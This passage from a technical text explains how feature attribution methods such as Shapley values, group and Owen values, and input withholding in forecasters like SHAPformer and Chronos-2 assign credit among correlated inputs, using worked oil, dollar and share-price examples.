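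The same thing can reverse the sign of a real effect. Suppose oil equals demand minus the dollar, and the share equals oil plus demand, because demand also helps the company directly. A rise of 1 in the dollar then lowers the share by 1, and a forecaster that has only the dollar gives it the correct weight of −1. After the modeller adds oil, demand equals oil plus the dollar, so the best forecast is twice oil plus the dollar. The dollar's weight is now +1 because the network uses the dollar as evidence of demand. If oil holds steady while the dollar rises, demand must have risen.

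Cinelli and colleagues describe a well-known medical case that may have this structure. Babies of mothers who smoke have a higher risk of death, but among babies with low birth weight, those whose mothers smoke have a lower risk. A small baby whose mother doesn't smoke must be small for another reason, such as a birth defect, which may be more dangerous than smoking. The lower risk is therefore probably not a sign that smoking protects small babies.

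Including an intermediate step as an input is sometimes correct. Someone who wants only the dollar's direct effect, with oil held fixed, should include oil, but this works only if no hidden factor affects both oil and the share. In the last example, demand affects both, so the forecaster gives the dollar +1 even though its direct effect is 0.

Economics textbooks often treat a control as safe if its value was settled before the supposed cause acted. Cinelli and colleagues give several counterexamples, including the variable that affects only oil. Using only inputs that predate the target protects a forecaster even less. It rules out direct consequences of the target, at least if the data contain no timing errors, but it does not rule out common causes, suppressors or intermediate steps.

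These rules mean that we usually can't read every weight in one forecaster as an effect. Estimating oil's effect requires controlling for demand, but oil may be an unsuitable control when estimating the dollar's effect, so the two estimates could require different sets of inputs. A modeller who chooses inputs for accuracy will normally keep all of them, since suppressors and colliders can improve a forecast as much as common causes do.

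### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

If the causal graph is known, a Shapley value can take it into account. Asymmetric Shapley values do this by counting only the orders of adding inputs in which causes come before their effects, so a cause gets credit for whatever it changes further down the chain. Causal Shapley values instead change how the calculation fills in missing inputs. *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) describes them as replacing the usual conditional distribution with an interventional one. Setting the dollar then changes the likely values of oil if the dollar affects oil, but not if the two are correlated only because a third factor moves both.

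The forecaster from the section on intermediate steps shows how much this can matter. It outputs 0.8 times oil and ignores the dollar. On a day when the dollar is up by 1 and oil is down by 0.5, the forecast is −0.4. Marginal Shapley values give all of this to oil, and conditional values give −0.2 to each input. The other two methods depend on the graph:

| Assumed relation | Asymmetric values: dollar, oil | Causal values: dollar, oil |
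|---|---|---|
| The dollar moves oil | −0.4, 0 | −0.2, −0.2 |
| Oil moves the dollar | 0, −0.4 | 0, −0.4 |
| A third factor moves both | −0.2, −0.2 | 0, −0.4 |

Every row uses the same forecaster and data. Only the assumption changes, yet the share of the forecast attributed to the dollar ranges from zero to 100%.

Averaging the asymmetric values in the first two rows gives the conditional values, which is why Rozenfeld prefers explicit causal assumptions to hidden ones. One drawback is that asymmetric values do not satisfy Shapley's symmetry condition. Two inputs that add the same amount to every set can receive different credit just because one causes the other.

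The main objection is that the graph is usually unknown. Sivill and Flach cite an argument that this seriously limits the adoption of both methods. Haufe and colleagues cite work on how people can change a model's decision. It shows that exact recommendations generally require full knowledge of the causal system, which observational data alone can't provide. The problem is particularly hard in markets, where oil and the dollar may each affect the other. Daily closing prices may also be too coarse to show which one moved first.

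Knowing the causal graph among the inputs does not reveal hidden common causes. In the first example, oil is the only input, so marginal, conditional, asymmetric and causal Shapley values all give it full credit. These values divide the forecast among the forecaster's inputs, and demand is not one of them. Causal and asymmetric values are therefore best suited to intermediate steps, where the driver is among the inputs but another input has received its credit.

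*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows what a correct graph can add. It trained a network to predict how far a cell had developed, using gene activity data from a simulator in which a known set of genes regulates the others. A causal version of integrated gradients identified the regulating genes better than DeepSHAP and ordinary integrated gradients for every transition between cell states. However, the method received the simulator's own gene network as its graph, so the test does not show how well it would work with a partly wrong graph, which is the best a market analyst could hope to have. The experiment left out causal and conditional Shapley values because they would have needed too much computation.

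Tests of attribution methods on time series often use a different standard. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* compares attributions with a graph of what the model depends on, not with the causes of the target. By this standard, the dollar should no longer receive credit once oil becomes an input. A method could pass this test and still fail to identify a driver of the market.

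### Explaining the model or the world

Defenders of attribution methods can reply that attributions are meant to explain the model, not to reveal causes. Janzing and colleagues made this distinction when they argued for marginal Shapley values, and Vowels agrees that researchers generally present such methods this way.

The reply is correct but incomplete. In the foreign index example, −2 is the right credit for the currency when explaining what the forecaster computes. If the data supplier sent a wrong exchange rate, the forecast would change by the full amount of the error. A trader responsible for checking data should know that, so an attribution of zero would be dangerous.

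Haufe and colleagues answer that people rarely want to know only this. They want to check a model against expert knowledge, make scientific discoveries or decide what to change, all of which require information about how the data arose. Even checking the model alone can go wrong. If a hiring model gives weight to applicants' sex, it may be using sex to predict performance, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another input. The attribution can look the same in both cases, although an auditor would judge them very differently. Simpler models don't remove the ambiguity, since the examples here are already linear.

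*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) explains forecasts for the retailer Corporación Favorita by adding groups of inputs one at a time. It says that a large attribution to promotions means the model relies on them, not that they cause sales, because promotions may coincide with other influences on demand.

Readers may not heed such warnings. Haufe and colleagues argue that if an explanation repeatedly highlights a suppressor, people may wrongly conclude that it carries essential information about the target, and may then adjust their own judgement to fit. This is plausible, but they support it with reasoning, not an experiment on suppressors. The experiments they cite studied how people use AI advice. Several found that explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and AI, and one concluded that people accept a recommendation whether or not it is correct.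 These results make it more likely that people misread explanations, but they don't measure how often readers mistake an attribution for a cause.

Published research offers more direct, though anecdotal, evidence. Besides the causal claims Neghab and colleagues made about oil, there are many examples outside finance. Vowels lists studies in psychology, genetics and epidemiology that used such methods to learn about the world, and discloses that he had done so himself.

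## Grouping, removing and withholding correlated inputs

Modellers can explain correlated inputs as a group, remove some of them before training, or use a forecaster that can run with some of them missing. All three make explanations easier to use or more stable, but they can hide how the forecaster works or what drives the target.

### Credit for a whole group

If an analyst can't reliably split credit between two inputs, they can give them joint credit instead. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies the ordinary Shapley formula to groups of inputs rather than single inputs. The members of a group always become known together, so the calculation never depends on which of them came first.

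Grouping also saves a lot of computation. Sorting 50 inputs into five groups reduces the number of sets of inputs from about 10¹⁵ to 32. The oil-share network's 160 inputs come from four series, so grouping by series leaves 16 sets instead of about 10⁴⁸.

Group values don't depend on how many copies of an input the data contains. In the earlier example of a forecaster that uses only oil, oil's conditional credit fell from 0.55 to 0.19 when the data contained nine copies of the unused energy index. If the nine copies form one group, oil's credit stays at 0.55 and the group gets 0.45, as a single copy would.

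Putting oil and the index in the same group also brings the marginal and conditional versions closer together. Suppose there is a third input, the dollar, which has a correlation of −0.3 with oil and which the forecaster does not use. On a day when oil and the index are up by 1 and the dollar is down by 1, the marginal version gives the energy group 1 and the dollar 0, while the conditional version gives them 0.85 and 0.15. The two versions differ by 0.15, compared with 0.45 when oil and the index were separate.

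*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves that the two versions are equal when the groups are independent of each other. In that case, models with nearly the same predictions also have nearly the same group values, which is not true of marginal values for single inputs. For example, the linear forecasters with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) on two identical inputs all give the pair a total credit of 1.

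But the last of these forecasters is much more sensitive than the first to an error in one input, and the group's credit on an ordinary day doesn't show this. If a supplier reports the second input half a unit too high, the forecast with weights of (5, −4) falls by 2, while the forecast with weights of (1, 0) doesn't change.

### Adding up the members' credit

Analysts often compute attributions for single inputs and add them up afterwards. Jullum and colleagues prove that this gives the same conditional values as treating each group as a unit if two conditions hold:

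- The model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group.
- The groups are independent of each other.

The nine copies of the index violate the second condition because they are correlated with oil. Their separate conditional values add up to 0.81, compared with 0.45 for the group. For marginal values, the first condition is enough, because when it holds, what one group adds to the forecast does not depend on the other groups.

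Even in a linear model, the permutation importance of a group can differ from the sum of its inputs' separate importances. For two standardised inputs with weights w1 and w2 and correlation ρ, shuffling each one separately raises the squared error by 2w1² and 2w2². Shuffling them together, in the same order, raises it by 2(w1² + w2² + 2ρw1w2). With ρ = 0.95 and weights of 0.5 each, the separate importances add up to 1, while the joint importance is 1.95. With the same correlation and weights of 5 and −4, they add up to 82, while the joint importance is 6.

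Grouping correlated inputs can make an explanation much clearer, as a credit example shows. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, trained a neural network on 50,000 simulated credit-card customers. Several of its ten inputs measured nearly the same thing. The researchers explained a refusal by comparing the applicant with a reference applicant whom the bank would accept, then repeated the calculation after merging the ten inputs into five groups. The table shows the results for an applicant with a predicted default probability of 86 percent, as shares of the gap between that applicant and the reference applicant.

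| Group | Separate credits, added up | Joint credit |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments (three inputs) | 76.8% | 75.7% |
| Credit age (one input) | 26.5% | 30.2% |
| Balances (two inputs) | −2.9% | −5.5% |
| Use of credit limits (two inputs) | −0.4% | −0.3% |
| Credit enquiries (two inputs) | 0% | 0% |

The largest of the three late-payment inputs had 31.3 percent on its own, barely more than credit age. As a group, late payments were clearly the main reason for the refusal. The two columns differ slightly because the network is not a sum of separate functions of the five groups.

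### Owen values

Some readers will still want to know how the credit divides inside a group. Owen values provide this by counting only the orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. For an input i in group B, the Owen value is

Σ Σ 1/(m b) × 1/[C(m − 1, |R|) × C(b − 1, |T|)] × [v(Q ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ T)].

Here m is the number of groups, b is the number of inputs in B, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The first sum runs over all sets R of other groups, whose inputs together form Q. The second runs over all sets T of other members of B.

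The members' Owen values add up to the group's Shapley value, so each of the nine copies of the index gets 0.05, for a total of 0.45. But if oil and the index form the only group, Owen values are the same as ordinary Shapley values, so the marginal and conditional splits differ as much as before. Owen values keep the disagreement between these two versions from affecting other groups, but they don't resolve which version to use.

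### Choosing the groups

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping inputs either by practical meaning or by statistical dependence. They say there is no gold standard and that comparing several groupings can help.

Clustering is the usual way to group inputs by dependence. It starts with each input on its own and repeatedly merges the most closely related groups, producing a tree that the analyst can cut at any level. Miroshnikov and colleagues measure dependence with the maximal information coefficient instead of ordinary correlation, because it also detects nonlinear relations. In markets, the clusters may change over time. BP and crude oil were strongly correlated in some 40-day windows and negatively correlated in others, so clustering could group them in one period and separate them in the next. Groups based on meaning, such as "energy prices", at least keep the same members from one report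 to another.

The choice of groups can reverse an explanation. In *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* (2023), Krell, Kamangir and colleagues studied this with FogNet, which predicts fog at a Texas airport 24 hours ahead. Its input is 384 weather maps in five groups of physically related variables. They measured permutation importance by shuffling small patches of a map, whole maps or whole groups, then added the scores for patches and maps to get totals for each group.

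The group with surface moisture and visibility ranked first by the summed scores for patches or maps, but last when whole groups were shuffled. The group with temperature and humidity at different heights had almost no importance by the summed patch scores, but substantial importance when it was shuffled as a whole. This makes physical sense because the temperature at one height is of little use in predicting fog, but an increase in temperature with height is very useful, and shuffling one patch hardly disturbs that pattern. A bond-price forecaster might similarly use the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, which can't be worked out from one rate alone.

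Some of the disagreement may be noise. Only 67 of the 2,228 test cases had fog. Three repetitions of the patch test also gave quite different maps of which patches mattered, although the totals for each map were fairly consistent. When Krell and colleagues retrained the network without one group at a time, all five groups had similar importance, which suggests that the remaining groups could largely replace the missing one. They recommend treating each grouping as a different question about the model instead of looking for one correct ranking.

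Finer detail is therefore not always more accurate, as the 2×2 blocks in the sea-temperature tests also showed.

### BlockCIR

Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, propose a group score called BlockCIR that needs only a table of inputs and model outputs. It first subtracts a typical value from each input and from the output. It then multiplies the input by the output for every row. If N is the sum of these products and D is the sum of their absolute values, the input's score is

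½ (1 + N/D).

The score is 1 if the input and the output are always on the same side of their typical values, 0 if they are always on opposite sides, and ½ if there is no overall tendency. For a group, the method sums N and D over its members before applying the formula, so a group of exact copies gets the same score as one copy.

This makes the group score a weighted average of its members' scores, so opposite effects cancel. If oil scores 0.9, the dollar scores 0.1 and both have the same D, their group scores 0.5, the same as an irrelevant input. The weights also depend on units unless the analyst standardises the inputs.

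A more serious limitation is that the method does not measure how the model responds to a change in an input. For the forecaster that uses only oil, with normally distributed inputs and ρ = 0.9, oil scores 1 and the unused index scores 0.99. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the scores describe associations, not causes. They also tested how well the eight top-ranked inputs alone could support prediction. Average classification accuracy was 62 percent when their single-input score ranked the inputs, compared with 73 to 77 percent for six other methods. BlockCIR may be a quick way to summarise which groups move with a forecast, but it is weak evidence about how the forecaster works.

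### Removing inputs

Removing redundant inputs before training gives the reader a shorter list of inputs to interpret. It can also make the importance ranking more stable, because the network has fewer ways to obtain the same information. But the scores of the remaining inputs then include importance they would have shared with the inputs the modeller removed.

Suppose the target is y = x1 + x2, where both inputs are standardised drivers with a correlation of 0.8. If the modeller removes x2, the best weight on x1 rises from 1 to 1.8, and the forecast still explains 90 percent of the variance. A faithful attribution now credits x1 with 1.8 units for each unit it is above average, although its own effect is 1. If the true weights are w1 and w2 and the correlation is ρ, the remaining input's weight is w1 + ρw2. An input with no effect of its own therefore gets a weight of ρw2 and can take all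 the credit as a proxy for the missing driver.

Removing inputs can also hide instability. When two inputs are similar, small differences between samples may decide which one the modeller keeps, as with the lasso. Retraining the final network from new random starts would then give consistent explanations, because every run uses the same selected inputs. Modellers could reveal the problem by repeating the selection on other years of data, or by publishing a list of the removed inputs and their correlations with those that remain.

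### Components and the order of inputs

Instead of removing inputs, a modeller can replace them with uncorrelated combinations. Principal component analysis is the standard method. It finds the combination with the largest variance, then the one with the largest remaining variance that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For two standardised inputs with a positive correlation, the first component is proportional to their sum and the second to their difference.

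Principal components suit the way networks learn, because networks learn the weight on the sum of two nearly identical inputs long before the weight on their difference. If the inputs are jointly normal, the components are also independent, so marginal and conditional attributions agree for a linear forecaster. But the components can hide which inputs the forecaster uses. If x1 and x2 have correlation ρ = 0.9, a forecaster equal to x1 gets 95 percent of its variance from the shared component and 5 percent from the difference. A reader who sees 95 percent credited to a "general energy factor" can't tell that the forecaster ignores x2, the energy index.

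With many inputs, each component can mix all of them, in proportions that depend on the period. If the correlation between two inputs becomes negative, their difference varies more than their sum, so the first component switches from their sum to their difference. Removing correlation can also harm other parts of an explanation. When Sengupta and colleagues transformed the inputs to be uncorrelated, their measure of how well the top-ranked inputs suffice for prediction fell from 0.88 to 0.32.

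Another method keeps the first input as it is and removes from the second whatever the first can predict. For y = x1 + x2 with ρ = 0.8, the second input becomes the remainder r = x2 − 0.8x1, and the target becomes

y = 1.8x1 + r.

The target's variance is 3.6, of which x1 contributes 1.8² = 3.24, or 90 percent, and r contributes 0.36, or 10 percent. If the modeller starts with x2 instead, x2 contributes 90 percent. The forecasts are identical and the two inputs have equal effects, so which input appears nine times as important depends only on the order.

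For this target, whichever input comes first gets a share of (1 + ρ)/2, which is 75 percent at ρ = 0.5 and 97.5 percent at ρ = 0.95. Averaging over both orders gives each input half, as a Shapley value for explained variance does. Using only one order makes sense if there is reason to believe that one input affects the other, and the report should state that reason.

### How many inputs people can use

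Experiments with people give only partial support for the idea that grouping and removing inputs makes explanations easier to use. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model had either two or eight inputs. Some participants saw its weights, and others saw only the inputs and the predictions. The models were functionally identical, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation. About 3,800 people took part in the series of experiments.

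People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at predicting the model's output for a new apartment, but they did not follow its predictions more closely than the other participants did. Seeing the weights also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

A short list of inputs may therefore help a trader predict the forecaster's output without helping them notice when it is wrong. The evidence is indirect, because most people know apartment prices better than market forecasts, and a linear model's weights are simpler than a network's attributions. It still suggests that researchers should measure whether people notice errors, as well as whether they can predict the output.

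### Forecasters that can run without an input

Some forecasters can run on whichever inputs are available, so explaining them doesn't require the invented values that create unrealistic combinations.

Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, designed such a forecaster, called SHAPformer, for electricity demand. It takes one week of hourly data and forecasts the next week. A transformer is a network that combines pieces of information by attention: it gives each piece a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes a weighted average. SHAPformer uses this mechanism as follows:

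1. It divides past demand into seven groups, one for each day, and makes each other series, such as temperature or the holiday calendar, a group of its own.
2. To withhold a group, it sets that group's attention scores to minus infinity. Their weights become exactly zero, so no information from the group reaches the rest of the network.
3. During training, it hides each group with a probability of 50 percent in every example. The network therefore learns to forecast from incomplete inputs.
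4. To explain a forecast, it runs the network on every possible set of groups. With the 13 groups in the real data, there are 2¹³ = 8,192 sets.
5. It calculates Owen values, which first treat past demand as one group alongside the other series and then divide its credit among the seven days.

Withholding a past day's demand also withholds the other inputs for that day. Hertel and colleagues assume this hardly matters, because those inputs mainly help the network interpret the demand.

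The method loses very little accuracy. On data from the German grid operator TransnetBW, SHAPformer's typical error was 265.9 megawatts, compared with 263.1 for an ordinary transformer. The difference is negligible because each figure varied by more than 9 megawatts between training runs. SHAPformer took about 13 times as long to train, but it explained a forecast in 0.6 seconds. SHAP's permutation explainer, the standard method for explaining the ordinary transformer's forecasts, took about eight minutes.

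Hertel and colleagues also generated 120,000 artificial examples in which demand depended on the hour, weekday, month, holidays and a multiplier that varied over time. They added two inputs that were pure noise. They calculated the correct attributions by applying SHAP to the formulas that produced the data. SHAPformer's average attributions were close to these, except that its attribution for the month was too low. The permutation explainer was less accurate than SHAPformer for past demand, the hour and the weekday. Both methods attributed almost nothing to the noise inputs, while two other methods attributed some of the demand to them.

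The test somewhat favours SHAPformer, because the correct attributions account for relations between inputs, as conditional values do. Hertel and colleagues note that other explanations could be valid if the goal were only to describe the model. The noise inputs were also an easy test because they were unrelated to everything else. An energy index with no effect of its own would be harder to identify as irrelevant, since it can stand in for oil.

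In the oil example, a network trained this way should learn to forecast x1 when it has oil and 0.9x2 when it has only the index. On a day when both inputs equal 1, the Shapley values are then 0.55 for oil and 0.45 for the index, the same as the conditional values. The calculation uses no unrealistic combinations of inputs, but it still gives nearly half the credit to the index, which has no effect on the forecast when oil is available.

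Hertel and colleagues argue that SHAPformer's explanations are true both to the model and to the data. The explanations correctly describe how this network's forecasts change as inputs become available. But a trader normally supplies every input and may want to know what would happen if one were wrong. In this example, an error in the index doesn't change the forecast, so an attribution of 0.45 to the index would be misleading.

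### Pretrained forecasters with withheld inputs

Many pretrained forecasters accept histories of different lengths and different numbers of inputs, so analysts can withhold inputs without training a special network. Hertel and colleagues did this with Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS in their 2026 work on the same grid operator. To withhold the oldest demand data, they shortened the history. For more recent periods, they marked the values as missing in Chronos-2 and deleted the rows in TabPFN-TS. To withhold temperature, sunshine or holidays, they removed them from the input.

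With seven groups, an explanation required 128 combinations and took about five seconds with Chronos-2 and six minutes with TabPFN-TS. When every group was missing, the researchers used average past demand as the forecast, so one artificial value remained. They did not train the models further on these combinations, so the forecasts from incomplete inputs may be worse than the best possible ones.

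| | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS |
|---|---|---|
| Credit to past demand | 89% | 87% |
| Credit to holidays | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Credit to temperature | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Credit to sunshine | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Reduction in average error from adding all three | 27% | 31% |

The three added inputs received only 11 to 13 percent of the credit but reduced the error by more than a quarter. Most of the credit reflects the regular daily and weekly pattern, which past demand already reveals, while the added inputs help on unusual days. Removing them because of their low credit would make the forecasts much worse.

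The models also handled redundant information differently. The holiday input marked Sundays as well as public holidays, and a network can also identify Sundays from past demand. TabPFN-TS used the holiday input to forecast lower demand on Sundays, while Chronos-2 relied mainly on the weekly pattern in past demand. Their average errors were similar, at 163 and 156 megawatts respectively. Withholding inputs revealed this difference, but it can't show that either approach is more correct.

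*On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to two more pretrained forecasters, TiRex-2 and Google's TimesFM-3. The models forecast nine hourly series from energy, transport, traffic and water supply. They received the hour, weekday and holidays in seven formats, which used between one and 32 inputs.

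Two of the formats show the effect of putting the same information in one input or two. The first gave the average past value for each hour and weekday, with holidays as an eighth weekday. The second gave two averages for each hour, one by weekday and one by holiday status. The table shows the average error on holidays, relative to the error that repeating the values from a week earlier would give over the model's history.

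| Forecaster | No calendar input | One combined input | Two separate inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 2.23 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 2.82 | 1.22 | 1.36 |
| TiRex-2 | 2.16 | 1.26 | 2.10 |
| TimesFM-3 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 1.03 |

Splitting the information made little difference to Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3, but it removed nearly all the benefit for TiRex-2. The attributions help explain why. With two inputs, most of the holiday credit moved to the holiday input in the other three models, but not in TiRex-2. In one example, the effects of TiRex-2's two calendar inputs nearly cancelled, so its holiday forecast was too high. Here, the division of credit between correlated inputs revealed a real fault in the model that the group's total would have hidden.

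The calendar inputs received 20 to 34 percent of the credit on holidays and at most 14 percent on other days. But inputs that received credit did not always improve the forecast. On ordinary days, the calendar inputs received more credit in TimesFM-3 than in Chronos-2, yet TimesFM-3's error rose slightly, from 0.60 without them to 0.61 with one and 0.63 with two. The analyst therefore has to measure the effect on accuracy separately.

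These results come from series with strong daily and weekly patterns. Share prices are much harder to forecast, and a pretrained model may respond less sensibly when an analyst withholds a market input. Withholding also can't correct a false relation the model has learned, such as the responses to ineffective inputs in Bai's experiment.

### Reporting a correlated set

An analyst explaining a forecast that uses correlated inputs should start with the credit for the whole group of correlated inputs, calculated jointly. The report should name the inputs in the group, explain why they belong together, and state how strongly they are correlated and how much those correlations have changed over time. It should also list any close substitutes that the modeller removed before training.

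As a second step, the analyst should report how credit is divided within the set and name the method used. Marginal values are more useful for checking the effect of a wrong data entry, while withheld or conditional values are more useful for deciding whether an input could be dropped. In either case, the analyst should give the range across retrained networks, and the average if it helps. Calculating the set's credit under a second reasonable grouping would show whether the main conclusion depends on the first.

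The report should also give the change in accuracy when the modeller retrains without each member in turn and without the whole set. If removing either oil or the index alone hardly affects accuracy but removing both does, the two are substitutes.

For the oil-share network, a short explanation with invented figures might read:

> Energy prices (crude oil and the energy-share index, correlation 0.9) raised today's forecast by 1.0 percentage point. Across 20 retrained networks, their combined contribution ranged from 0.9 to 1.1 points, but oil's part ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, so the data do not support ranking the two. Retraining without only one of them barely changes the error, while retraining without both raises it by 4 percent. These figures describe the forecaster and do not show that either input moves the share price.
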